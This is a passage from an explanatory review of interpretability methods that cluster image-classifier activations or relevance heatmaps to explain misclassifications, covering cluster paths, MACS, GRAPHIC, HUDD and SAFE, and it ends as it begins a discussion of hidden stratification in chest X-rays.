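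The size of the improvement depends on how the pictures were chosen. Choosing pictures with an early settling depth in training favours those on which an early vote should do well, because their neighbours in the early layers already agreed with the label. This selection also requires the true label and networks trained on the picture, so nobody can make it for a new photograph. The result doesn't imply that the vote at layer 4 is better in general.

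### What the layer of a mistake reveals

The layer at which the neighbours' votes turn against the right label narrows down where to look for the confusion, but that layer depends on the method used to analyse the representations. Baldock and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries instead of comparing neighbours. After the first convolution, it could already separate all the CIFAR-10 training pictures by class, while the neighbours' votes were still often wrong. One method might therefore lead an analyst to place the confusion in an early layer, and the other in a much later one.

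A picture's settling depth also depends on how the network was trained. In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues taught networks to tell horses from deer, but changed the training so that it no longer rewarded large gaps between the class scores. The same training pictures then formed clear groups only in the last layers. The altered network was also less accurate, at 69.5% compared with 87.6%.

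The same pattern of votes can have different causes. When Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels, the early layers grouped the mislabelled pictures with their original class, and the later layers moved them towards the memorised label. The votes for ostriches also change in the later layers, even though the ostriches were labelled correctly. A mislabelled picture can also have the same pair of depths as a correctly labelled one that looks like another class, and a corrupted photograph can have the same pair as a picture of a rare kind of bird.

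A change in the votes also doesn't show that the layer where it happens is at fault. In the invented example, the cat's neighbours are mostly cats at the first layer and mostly dogs at the second. The second layer may have discarded something that distinguishes cats, or the first may already have represented the ears badly in a way that didn't show up in its nearest neighbours. To find out which happened, someone would have to alter the representation at one layer, run the rest of the network and see whether the answer changes.

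### Newer methods: MACS and GRAPHIC

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) present a method called MACS in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. It is meant to detect errors on ordinary images, as well as images that are unfamiliar or deliberately altered. MACS clusters the activations at several layers and checks whether an image's sequence of clusters is typical of the class the network predicted.

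Modern networks can produce over a million activations for one picture, so MACS first shortens the activation vectors. Many layers multiply their input by a weight matrix, which amplifies some directions in the input and almost eliminates others. MACS uses singular value decomposition to find the most amplified directions and keeps only those. This partly addresses the concern that distances between representations reflect differences that don't affect later layers, but it uses only one layer's weights at a time.

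MACS then fits a Gaussian mixture, a clustering method in which a picture can belong partly to several clusters. It relates the clusters to the class labels to estimate the class probabilities at each layer. These estimates form a map of how the classification develops through the network. The final score measures how well a picture's map matches the typical map for the predicted class.

An image of a cat that is grouped with cats in the early layers and with dogs in the later ones should get a low score, because most dog images aren't grouped that way. An image of a bird that resembles an airplane at every layer should match the typical airplane and get a high score, even though it is misclassified. Capelli and colleagues report that MACS outperformed leading methods with a fraction of the computation in experiments with VGG16, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They also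 compared MACS with the network's own confidence.

*The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) studies classes instead of individual pictures. Its method, GRAPHIC, trains a linear classifier, of the same form as the network's final layer, on the activations of a hidden layer. The training uses both the true labels and the network's answers. GRAPHIC then applies the classifier to new pictures and records how often it mistakes each class for each of the others.

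GRAPHIC treats this record as a graph, in which each class is a point and each arrow shows how often one class is mistaken for another. An algorithm groups the classes so that more of the confusion falls within groups than would if the arrows were random. Repeating this for different layers and stages of training shows when the groups form. In tests on a convolutional network and a transformer, with two image collections, groups such as animals and trees emerged as training went on, and confusion between groups fell. Classes became easier to separate with each layer of the convolutional network, but harder over some of the early layers of the transformer.

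The graphs also contained an unexpected link between "flatfish" and "man", possibly because people photograph flatfish in an angler's hands. A graph of classes can't show whether this is the reason, or why the network misclassified a particular fish. In another case, Fröhlich and colleagues concluded that the network was using seasonal colours to tell tree species apart, and suggested training it on more varied pictures.

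## Cluster paths through the layers

MACS reduces an image's sequence of clusters to a single score. Other methods keep the sequence and group the images that share it, so an analyst can compare a misclassified image with others in its group. The most detailed study of this kind is *Cluster Paths*, which Nicholas Kroeger and Vincent Bindschaedler released in October 2025.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler run training pictures through a trained network, apply k-means to the internal representations at each chosen layer separately, and store the centroids. They leave out the earliest layers, which they expect to detect only simple features. For a new picture, the program finds the nearest centroid at each layer. A picture nearest to centroid 2 at the first layer, centroid 5 at the second and centroid 1 at the third has the path 2→5→1. The numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 2 at one layer is unrelated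 to cluster 2 at the next.

The method relies on the hypothesis that if two pictures have the same path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts and will treat them alike.

### Earlier methods

Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, grouped each layer's activations with Gaussian mixtures and estimated how often images in each cluster at one layer move to each cluster at the next. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they traced an image of a car that the network had classified as a truck. At the third layer, the image was in a cluster whose members went on to either car or truck clusters. It moved to a truck cluster and stayed in truck clusters until the output. They attributed the error to the unusual view of the car from behind, which they thought looked like the front of a truck.

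For convolutional networks, they clustered the activations at each position in the picture, so one picture contains many clusters at every layer. To trace a cluster s back to the layer below, they gave each lower cluster t a score:

score(t) = n_t × log( P(t | s) / P(t) )

Here n_t is the number of times t occurs in the area that feeds into s, P(t) is how common t is in general, and P(t | s) is how common it is in areas that feed into s. A cluster that occurs ten times and is twice as common there as in general scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. A cluster that occurs fifty times but is only as common there as in general scores 0.

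With this score, Konforti and colleagues examined a pineapple that VGG-16 had classified as a swing. They interpreted the highest-scoring clusters in the top layer as showing a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage, and traced the rope shape back to vertical lines in lower layers. The rope-like lines are a plausible but untested reason for the answer "swing". A high score only means that two clusters tend to occur together. Konforti and colleagues also used the class labels to form the clusters, so the clusters don't simply reflect how the network groups its activations.

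İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, drew on deep k-nearest neighbours but replaced the neighbours with k-means clusters. In a network trained on MNIST, four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros, and the average picture for each path suggested a different style of handwriting. Other paths were rare. For example, a few pictures passed through a cluster of mostly sixes, but the network still classified them as zeros. İrsoy and Alpaydın present these as unusual pictures, not mistakes.

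A third method tries to measure how much one cluster contributes to another. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, cluster image regions at each layer and treat each cluster as a concept. To link two concepts, they calculate whether moving the earlier layer's activations slightly towards the earlier concept would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. When they suppressed concepts in several networks, accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions.

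Kowal and colleagues give one example of an error, a tricycle that a ResNet-50 classified as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, while the collapsible hood and the background were closest to rickshaw concepts. They say only that these "may cause the error". Their suppression experiment shows that the concepts matter for accuracy in general, but they didn't use it to test whether suppressing the hood concept would correct this classification.

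### Purity, agreement and faithfulness

*Cluster Paths* adds measures that the earlier work lacked. A path's purity is the purity of the group of pictures that share it, and a data set's weighted purity is the average over all paths, weighted by the number of pictures in each. Purity tends to rise as paths contain fewer pictures, and it would be 1 if every picture had its own path, so it is hard to interpret without the number of paths. K clusters at each of L layers give K^L possible paths, so five clusters at each of four layers give 625.

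Path agreement compares a picture with an altered copy, such as a slightly rotated one. It is the share of layers at which both fall into the same cluster:

agreement = 1 − (number of layers where the clusters differ) / L

If the original picture has the path 2→1→2→4 and the copy has 2→1→0→4, the agreement is 0.75. Both pictures go through the same trained network, so their agreement doesn't show whether the clusters would reappear after retraining.

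Faithfulness is how well the path alone predicts the network's answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler train a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, on the paths of 80% of the pictures. They count how often the forest gives the same answer as the network on the remaining 20%. Because they compare the forest's answers with the network's rather than with the true labels, a perfectly faithful forest would also reproduce the network's mistakes.

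### Cats with red patches and dogs with blue ones

Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a spurious cue to test whether the paths would expose it. They added a patch of 8 by 8 pixels to each 32-by-32 picture of a cat or dog from CIFAR-10. In 90% of the pictures, the patch was red for a cat and blue for a dog. They trained a small convolutional network on these pictures and tested it on new ones.

The network classified 96.5% of the test pictures correctly when the patches followed the same rule, but only 54% when the colours were random. A network that used only colour would get about 95% and 50%. In the first case, it would be right for the 90% of pictures with a reliable patch and about half of the rest. The network had therefore learned little about the animals.

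Kroeger and Bindschaedler then clustered four layers, using two clusters for each of the first three layers and three clusters for the last. Three paths contained 9,997 of the 10,000 training pictures.

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed, about 80 to 90 of each |

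The first two paths follow colour more closely than animal. Only two pictures on the first path had no blue patch, so almost all of its 52 cats must have had one. The paper doesn't give the network's answers for these cats, but they were probably "dog", and the blue patch would be a good explanation.

The evidence that colour determined the answers is the fall in accuracy when the researchers changed the colours. The paths alone don't establish this, and the researchers could have measured the fall without clustering anything. Weighted purity also fell, from 0.96 to 0.54, but these values are almost the same as the accuracies. If every picture on a path gets the same answer, and that answer is the path's most common class, purity and accuracy are equal by definition.

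The paths show that red and blue patches were already separate at the first clustered layer. Pictures with other patch colours share their first three clusters with the red ones, but this is weak evidence that the network treated a green patch, for example, as red. With only two clusters per layer, those pictures had to join either red or blue.

This was also an easy test, because the researchers knew what the cue was and could count the colours on each path. Finding an unknown cue requires someone to notice what the pictures have in common.

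### The hair-colour classifier

The second experiment had no planted cue. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to classify people as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. It classified 90% of the training pictures and 87% of the test pictures correctly. Five clusters at each of four layers gave 625 possible paths. A set of 10,000 training pictures followed 131 of them, and the 40 most common contained about 93% of the pictures.

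The researchers then looked at up to 40 pictures from each of six paths. The table covers the five paths whose errors, or lack of errors, they discussed. The first two columns come from the clustering, the network's answers, and CelebA's labels. The last two show what the researchers saw in the pictures and what they concluded.

| Path and answer | Pictures with another label | What the pictures seemed to share | Suggested reason for the errors |
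|---|---|---|---|
| 4→0→0→2, blond | Several brown | Mostly women with dark-blond hair, warm backgrounds | Background colour and gender |
| 3→0→0→2, blond | None among those shown | Platinum hair, black or white backgrounds | None needed |
| 2→2→4→2, blond | 4 of 8 | Very light brown hair, the same hairstyles | Wrong or ambiguous labels |
| 1→1→2→4, grey | 1 | Men in formal suits, dark-grey hair | Clothes and shade of hair |
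| 1→3→3→3, brown | 5 black | Men in business clothes, short dark hair | Ambiguous labels |

The researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of observation. The misclassified picture on the grey path looked like the others on its path, which they took as a sign that the label was right and that the man's clothes and hair shade had influenced the network. The five men with black-hair labels also looked like the others on their path, but here the researchers concluded that the labels were ambiguous. Either explanation fits the path, so someone would have to check the labels to choose between them, preferably without knowing the network's answers.

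The brown-haired women classified as blond are the best candidates for real mistakes by the network. But the correctly classified blondes on the same path also had warm backgrounds, so the background doesn't distinguish the errors from the successes. A more useful comparison would be whether the network classifies brown-haired people as blond more often when the background is warm, which the study doesn't report. Even if the network does, the cause might be warm light making their hair look lighter, rather than the background itself. Changing only the background would test which of these misleads the network.

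Results from CRAFT, another method for finding concepts in a network's activations, offer some support. CRAFT also estimates how important each concept is to a class, and when Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied it to the same network, warm orange hues ranked second for "blond", after hair highlights. This makes it more likely that warm colours influence the answer "blond" in general, but doesn't show that they caused these particular errors.

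The paper describes cluster paths as providing "layer-wise statistical correlation as opposed to causal, neuron-specific guarantees", which fits the evidence better than its claim about root causes. The paths identified groups of pictures worth inspecting, and the people who inspected them proposed the causes.

### How much of the network's answer the path contains

If a path is to explain an answer, it should at least predict it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler measured the faithfulness of several versions of the paths for the hair-colour network:

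| Layers used | Clusters in the final layer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 5 | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | – | 78% |
| All four layers | 5 | 81% |
| All four layers | 10 | 88% |
| All four layers | 15 | About 90% |

The final layer consists of the five class scores, which fully determine the network's answer. The 71% shows how much is lost when five clusters replace the scores, and that these clusters don't match the five answers.

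Kroeger and Bindschaedler take the rise in faithfulness from 71% to 81% as evidence that the earlier layers are useful. Those layers do contain information about the answer, but part of the gain may come from compensating for the coarse clustering of the final layer. Adding clusters to the final layer, while leaving the earlier layers' clusters unchanged, raised faithfulness by almost as much again. Neither increase shows how the network used the earlier layers.

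A faithfulness of 90% is also weak evidence that the forest reproduces the network's mistakes. The network was right for about 90% of its training pictures, so a forest that always gave the correct hair colour would agree with it about 90% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes. The paper doesn't report faithfulness on the misclassified pictures, which is the relevant figure.

### Path changes without errors

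A picture's path might still warn of a mistake if it changed when the network was about to fail. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested this by altering 1,000 CelebA validation pictures. With moderate random noise (a standard deviation of 0.25), path agreement fell to 90% and accuracy to 93%. The paper reports 100% accuracy on the unaltered pictures, although the network's validation accuracy was 86%. "Accuracy" must therefore mean either how often the network kept its original answer or how often it was right on pictures it had originally classified correctly.

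Shifting the pictures had a larger effect on the paths. With shifts of up to 5% of the picture's width and height and scaling of up to 10%, agreement fell to 78% while accuracy stayed at 92%. The paper's text gives these figures for a rotation of 10 degrees with maximum scaling, but its table lists 87% agreement and 94% accuracy for that combination. Most of the drop came from the shift, which lowered agreement to 81% on its own.

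An agreement of 78% means that 22% of the cluster assignments changed, so at least 22% of the pictures changed path, and more if most changed at only one or two layers. Since accuracy fell by only 8 percentage points, well over half of the pictures that changed path caused no new error.

The paper interprets this as an early sign that the network's internal processing is becoming unstable, but there is a less worrying explanation. In the first clustered layer, each number in the vector still belongs to one place in the picture, so moving the face by a few pixels changes the vector even when the network detects the same features. K-means also draws sharp boundaries between clusters, so a picture near a boundary can change cluster after a very small movement. Path agreement can't distinguish these effects from a change that would matter in the later layers.

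### Rare paths and unfamiliar pictures

*Cluster Paths* also uses the rarity of a path to detect pictures unlike the training data. The researchers tested this on networks trained on CelebA, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using seven kinds of unfamiliar picture, including random noise and photographs from other collections. Path rarity distinguished familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an average AUROC of 0.97 for each network. The network's confidence gave 0.85, 0.96 and 0.72, and deep k-nearest neighbours gave 0.83, 0.95 and 0.79.

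These results are strong, but they don't validate the k-means paths that the researchers used to explain the hair-colour errors, because the detector builds its paths differently. It replaces each layer's activations with six summary numbers, such as their average and maximum, and clusters those with a Gaussian mixture. The researchers also chose the number of clusters using pictures from a collection that supplied one of the seven test sets, which may have helped on that set. The detector would not flag a brown-haired woman misclassified as blond if her picture followed one of the most common blond paths.

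### Paths in a vision transformer

The largest experiment used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a network that divides each picture into small squares and processes them together. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered three of its internal layers into 20 groups each and its 1,000 class scores into 100 groups. There are 800,000 possible paths through these groups, and 150,000 pictures followed 28,712 of them. The 100 most common paths contained 17% of the pictures, and the 1,000 most common contained 47%.

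To name the clusters, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini, a small multimodal language model, groups of pictures whose paths differed at only one layer. It suggested labels such as "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones" at the first layer, and "clear-sky backdrop" and "cloudy backgrounds" at the second. Some labels, such as "forms" and "shapes", were too vague to be useful. The researchers judged the labels by looking at the pictures and didn't test whether the named features affected the network's answers.

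They take the concentration of pictures on a few paths as a sign that people can inspect even a large network this way. That is reasonable for the 1,000 most common paths, which contain about 70 pictures each. The other 53% of the pictures are spread over 27,712 paths, averaging fewer than three per path. A misclassified picture on one of those paths may have no others to compare it with, and an error rate calculated from two or three pictures is almost meaningless. Using fewer clusters would make the groups larger, but the 100 final clusters already contain an average of ten classes each, which means many paths don't identify the class the network chose.

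## Grouping failures by root cause with HUDD and SAFE

A cluster path groups a misclassified picture with every other picture that follows the same route, including those the network classified correctly. Another approach is to cluster only the errors, in the hope that each group has its own cause. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) call such a group a root-cause cluster in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. Their method is HUDD, short for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks).

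HUDD was developed with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for cars. Safety standards require such companies to identify the situations in which a system might fail. One of the networks in the study, which works out where a driver is looking, misclassified 5,371 test pictures. HUDD sorted them into 16 clusters, so an engineer who looks at five pictures from each cluster would inspect 80, or 1.5% of the errors.

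Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. Clustering can suggest possible causes, but confirming one requires removing it and checking whether the errors decrease or disappear.

### Relevance and activation

HUDD doesn't cluster activations directly. It clusters relevance scores, which estimate how much each unit contributed to the network's answer. To calculate them, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the class that the network chose and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit's relevance is divided among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For a simple layer, let a_i be the activation of unit i, w_ik the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and R_k the relevance of unit k. Then

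R_i = Σ_k R_k × (a_i w_ik) / (Σ_j a_j w_jk)

where the calculation ignores negative weights.

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 has two inputs. The first has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. The second has an activation of 1 and a weight of 4, so it contributes 4. Their relevance scores are 2 and 4, so the first input is half as relevant as the second despite being four times as active. A third input with an activation of 100 and a weight of zero would have no relevance.

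This partly addresses the concern that distances between activations reflect differences that later layers ignore. But the scores only trace support for the class the network chose. If a network calls a cat a dog because it failed to detect the ears, the scores show what supported "dog" but not what evidence for "cat" was missing. They also don't show whether changing a relevant unit would change the answer.

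### From heatmaps to clusters

The relevance scores of all the units in a layer form a heatmap. HUDD uses these heatmaps as follows:

1. It computes a heatmap at every layer for each misclassified test picture.
2. It rescales the scores so that each layer's values run from 0 to 1, and measures the straight-line distance between every pair of heatmaps from the same layer.
3. At each layer, it applies hierarchical clustering with Ward's method, which merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the spread within clusters.
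4. It chooses the number of clusters at each layer, and then the layer whose clusters it will use.

For the last step, HUDD calculates a weighted distance within clusters:

D = (1/m) × Σ_j d_j × (n_j / n)

Here m is the number of clusters, d_j is the average distance between pairs of pictures in cluster j, n_j is the number of pictures in it, and n is the total number of pictures. HUDD increases the number of clusters until D stops falling sharply and then selects the layer with the lowest D.

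Fahmy and colleagues expect this layer to have the most cohesive clusters, but the formula also favours layers with more clusters. If the weighted average of the distances is 6 at two layers, D is 0.6 for the layer with 10 clusters and 0.3 for the layer with 20. Layers with fewer units also tend to have smaller distances. In AlexNet, which five of the six networks in the study use, one layer's heatmap has 43,264 scores and another's has 4,096. The selected layer is therefore not necessarily where the errors arose.

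The gaze network sorts pictures of eyes into eight directions, such as "top left" and "middle right". Fahmy and colleagues show five clusters of its errors. In two of them, the pupil was barely visible, and in another two, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. In the fifth, the eyes looked straight ahead. The network had no class for that direction, so more training pictures with the existing labels couldn't fix those errors.

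The fifth cluster also shows that HUDD doesn't simply sort errors by the network's answer, even though each heatmap starts from that answer's score. The network had classified some of the straight-ahead pictures as "top centre" and others as "top left", and other pictures wrongly classified as "top centre" were in one of the boundary clusters.

### How the clusters compared with known causes

To check the clusters without relying on anyone's impression of the pictures, Fahmy and colleagues used pictures from simulators. The simulator's settings record facts such as the angle of the gaze, the position of the head and the brightness of the light. The researchers measured how much less each setting varied within a cluster than among all the errors:

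reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster) / (variance among all the errors)

Every cluster had a positive reduction for at least one setting, but this is weak evidence because the gaze network had 13 settings, and even a random group of errors would probably vary less than average in some of them. Reductions of at least half are stronger evidence, and they occurred in all the gaze and head-pose clusters, 96% of the clusters for a network that locates facial landmarks, and 57% of those for a network that detects closed eyes.

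The researchers then listed values of these settings they expected to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes or a head turned as far as possible to one side. A cluster passed the test if one setting varied at most half as much within the cluster as across all the errors, and that setting's average there was close to a listed value. This was true of 13 of 15 gaze clusters (the paper elsewhere counts 16), 15 of 17 head-pose clusters and 8 of 14 closed-eye clusters.

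The test for gaze angles was lenient. Half of all possible angles counted as close to a boundary, since the boundaries are 45 degrees apart and an average only had to be within 11.25 degrees of one. A simpler way to find such groups would be to sort the errors by correct label and predicted label. If the network confuses "top centre" with "top right", the pictures probably lie near the boundary between them, so sorting would produce boundary groups without any heatmaps. The study doesn't compare HUDD with this method.

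Two of the head-pose clusters that failed the test contained faces with visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training pictures. The researchers hadn't listed teeth as a possible cause, so the clusters gave them a new hypothesis. Someone could test it by darkening the teeth and running the pictures through the network again.

Clustering only the errors can also hide a cause that all of them share. The head-pose network correctly classified 94% of its training pictures but only 44% of its test pictures. The training pictures showed six simulated faces, and the test pictures showed a seventh. The unfamiliar face is probably a major reason for the drop, but every misclassified test picture showed it, so it couldn't distinguish one cluster from another.

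### Retraining on pictures near the clusters

HUDD also uses the clusters to choose new training pictures. It computes heatmaps for a large set of unlabelled pictures and assigns each to the cluster that contains the most similar error. Because all the clusters consist of errors, even a picture that the network classifies correctly has a nearest cluster. HUDD therefore takes only a limited number of pictures for each cluster:

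number for cluster i = 0.3 × (test pictures) × (test error rate) × (cluster i's share of the errors)

For the gaze network, the total is 0.3 × 132,630 × 0.0405, or about 1,611, close to the 1,615 that HUDD selected from 72,500 new pictures. Engineers label only the selected pictures. HUDD then duplicates pictures from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, and continues training the network on this balanced set and the original training pictures.

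Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that used the same number of newly labelled pictures, chosen at random. One baseline retrained the network only on the pictures the network had misclassified, and the other retrained it on all of them. They repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives accuracy on the test pictures.

| Network | Before | HUDD | Random, errors only | Random, all |
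|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.77% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 91.65% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 66.30% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 72.02% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.63% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.63% | 96.67% |

HUDD beat the better baseline every time, but only by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. For five of the six networks, most of the improvement didn't depend on the clusters. With traffic signs, for example, accuracy rose 11.4 points with HUDD and 11.1 with random pictures.

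The new pictures may not account for all of the remaining improvement either. In the head-pose experiment, the random samples of 481 pictures contained an average of only 13 errors. The errors-only baseline duplicated these to make 697 training pictures, and accuracy still rose by 22.7 points, compared with 24.1 for HUDD. Neither baseline continued training on the original pictures alone, which would have shown how much the extra training contributed.

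HUDD also had an advantage over the baselines because it chose pictures that resembled the test errors, which the baselines didn't use, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test pictures. A second test set would show whether HUDD's lead holds for other pictures. The accuracies in the table cover all the test pictures together, so they don't test individual root causes. To do that, the researchers could have added new pictures for one cluster at a time and checked whether the errors in that cluster disappeared.

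### SAFE

HUDD needs access to the network's internals and a relevance formula for each type of layer. Companies often buy networks that they can't modify or inspect in this way. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed SAFE, which needs only the misclassified images.

SAFE runs these pictures through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on ImageNet, and records 512 numbers for each picture. Principal component analysis reduces these to 256, and DBSCAN clusters the results. SAFE sets DBSCAN's radius by measuring the distance from each picture to its nearest neighbour, sorting these distances and finding where they begin to rise sharply. It then tries several values for the minimum number of neighbours and keeps the one that gives the highest silhouette score.

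DBSCAN's minimum number of points affects whether rare failures form a cluster. Attaoui and colleagues show a cluster of ten pictures in which the eye is in an unusual position. With a minimum above ten, DBSCAN would have treated all ten as noise, and an engineer who looked only at the clusters wouldn't have seen them.

For the head-pose network, SAFE sorted the 1,580 errors into 20 clusters. In one cluster, the head's position hid the right eye, and in another it hid the left eye. Attaoui and colleagues consider the hidden eye a plausible cause of the errors. They also consider it useful to separate the two cases, because the training pictures might lack examples of only one.

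The tested network affects SAFE's clusters only by determining which pictures count as errors. Suppose two networks misclassify the same pictures, one because it relies on seeing both eyes and the other because it relies on the outline of the hair. SAFE would produce the same clusters for both. Its clusters can show what the misclassified pictures have in common, but not what either network computed from them. The buckle activation that Singla and colleagues found in a second network has the same limitation.

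SAFE can still help choose training pictures. It selects new pictures close to the core points of the clusters and adds them to the original training set. Attaoui and colleagues report accuracy improvements of up to 35% and better overall results than HUDD.

### Comparing 99 ways to cluster errors

HUDD and SAFE differ in both their features and their clustering algorithms, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, tested 99 combinations on six networks for cars. They used 11 kinds of features:

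- the heatmaps from the layer that HUDD selects
- relevance heatmaps for the input picture
- the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct pictures from a short list of numbers
- features from four networks pretrained on ImageNet, each with and without further training on the car pictures

They combined each of these with three options for dimensionality reduction (principal component analysis, UMAP or none) and three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that allows clusters to differ in density).

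To create errors with known causes, the researchers took pictures that a network handled correctly and altered them until it failed. They blurred or darkened some pictures, added noise, or shrank them inside a black border. In others they drew a mask, glasses or a hand over the face, or put an unfamiliar object on a car seat. The network succeeded before the alteration and failed after it, so the alteration caused the error. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a simulator setting that varies little within a cluster.

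For the altered pictures, the researchers calculated purity by alteration instead of by class. An alteration counted as covered if it accounted for at least 90% of the pictures in some cluster. They also tested natural errors from three of the networks, using simulator settings near troublesome values as the presumed causes. For these errors, a cause counted as covered if it was the most common one in some cluster, even if it fell below 90%. The table gives the average results with UMAP and DBSCAN.

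| Features | Purity, altered | Coverage, altered | Purity, natural | Coverage, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% | 87% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 87% | 95% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| Xception | 88.8% | 90.0% | 86% | 97% |
| HUDD heatmaps | 63.1% | 76.7% | 92% | 91% |
| Input heatmaps | 60.4% | 65.0% | 86% | 70% |
| Autoencoder | 62.9% | 54.6% | 83% | 76% |
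| VGG-16, trained further | 40.4% | 16.7% | 53% | 77% |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 without further training, combined with UMAP and DBSCAN, partly because this combination worked best for rare causes. Its coverage fell from 100% to 85% when an alteration accounted for less than 18% of the errors. With k-means in place of DBSCAN, coverage fell from 87% to 46%. No combination did well with alterations that accounted for less than 5% of the errors, though these rare alterations may matter most in safety work.

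The paper's figures conflict on whether HUDD does worse than the pretrained networks on altered pictures. The detailed results for the gaze, closed-eye and head-pose networks give purities of 70%, 59% and 68% for HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN. But a summary for the same three networks gives an average of 99%, which would put HUDD level with the pretrained networks.

As with cluster paths, high purity is easier to achieve with many small groups. The recommended combination produced 174 clusters and covered 28 of the 29 pairs of network and alteration, or about six clusters per pair. With k-means, purity was still 91.0% with only 24 clusters, but they covered 20 of the 29 pairs.

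The number of clusters also affects how much work the method saves. Attaoui and colleagues estimate a saving of 91%, but they count viewing a whole cluster as viewing one picture, because their software can play the cluster as a short animation. An engineer who instead looked at five pictures from each of the 174 clusters would view up to 870 of the 1,990 altered pictures, a saving of about 56%.

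The figure of five pictures began as an assumption in the HUDD study. Attaoui and colleagues later tested it in a user study and concluded that five random pictures per cluster were enough for people to identify the root cause correctly. Whether five are enough depends on the cluster's purity. In a large cluster with a purity of 94.3%, five random pictures all share the main cause about 75% of the time, compared with about 10% at a purity of 63.1%. Even when all five match, people have found a shared trait, which isn't necessarily the cause.

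### When outside features do as well as internal ones

Features from an unrelated network matched or beat HUDD's heatmaps on most of these measures. This may be because many errors come from visible properties of the images, such as blur or a hidden eye, which any good image network can detect. If so, an engineer who only wants to describe the errors may not need to look inside the tested network.

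Testing on altered pictures also gives an advantage to features that detect visible changes. Attaoui and colleagues point out that blur affects the whole picture, while a heatmap mostly reflects which parts the network relied on. HUDD might therefore group a blurred face with a darkened one because the network relied on the mouth in both. This lowers purity, since the alterations differ, but it may accurately reflect how the network processed the two faces. The test doesn't measure whether a method identifies how an alteration led to the error.

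The results of further training support this interpretation. When the researchers trained the pretrained networks further on car pictures without the alterations, the purity of VGG-16's clusters fell from 94.3% to 40.4%. They suggest that the features had become specialised for the driving tasks and no longer captured the alterations. The tested networks' own activations might do badly for the same reason, but they weren't among the 11 kinds of features compared.

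On natural errors, HUDD's heatmaps gave the purest clusters, at 92% compared with 87% for VGG-16. The difference is small and comes from only three networks, and VGG-16 covered more of the presumed causes. Still, the difference suggests that relevance may capture something about natural errors that appearance alone doesn't.

A follow-up method, SEDE, makes HUDD's clusters easier to test. As Attaoui and colleagues describe it, SEDE uses a simulator to generate images similar to those in each cluster, then derives a rule for the cluster in terms of the simulator's settings. A tester could generate new images that satisfy the rule and count how many the network gets wrong.

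Such a count needs the pictures that the network gets right, which HUDD and SAFE both leave out. The published figures allow a rough estimate for the gaze network. About 4,766 of its 5,371 errors, or 89%, had gaze angles within 11.25 degrees of a boundary. According to Fahmy and colleagues, the simulator chose angles evenly, so about half of the 132,630 test pictures should fall in that range. That gives an error rate of about 7.2% near a boundary and 0.9% elsewhere. Closeness to a boundary predicts errors for this network, although it classified about 93% of the pictures near one correctly. Methods that cluster correct and incorrect pictures together can make this comparison for traits that no simulator records.

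## Hidden subclasses and the chest drains in X-ray data

Image labels often omit the traits that distinguish a network's failures from its successes. A hospital may label an X-ray "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) without recording whether the patient has already been treated. Images of treated and untreated patients are then hidden subclasses, which are groups within a labelled class that have no labels of their own. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found that a network could do well on the pneumothorax class as a whole but badly on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

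### The chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, but radiologists often miss a small untreated pneumothorax.

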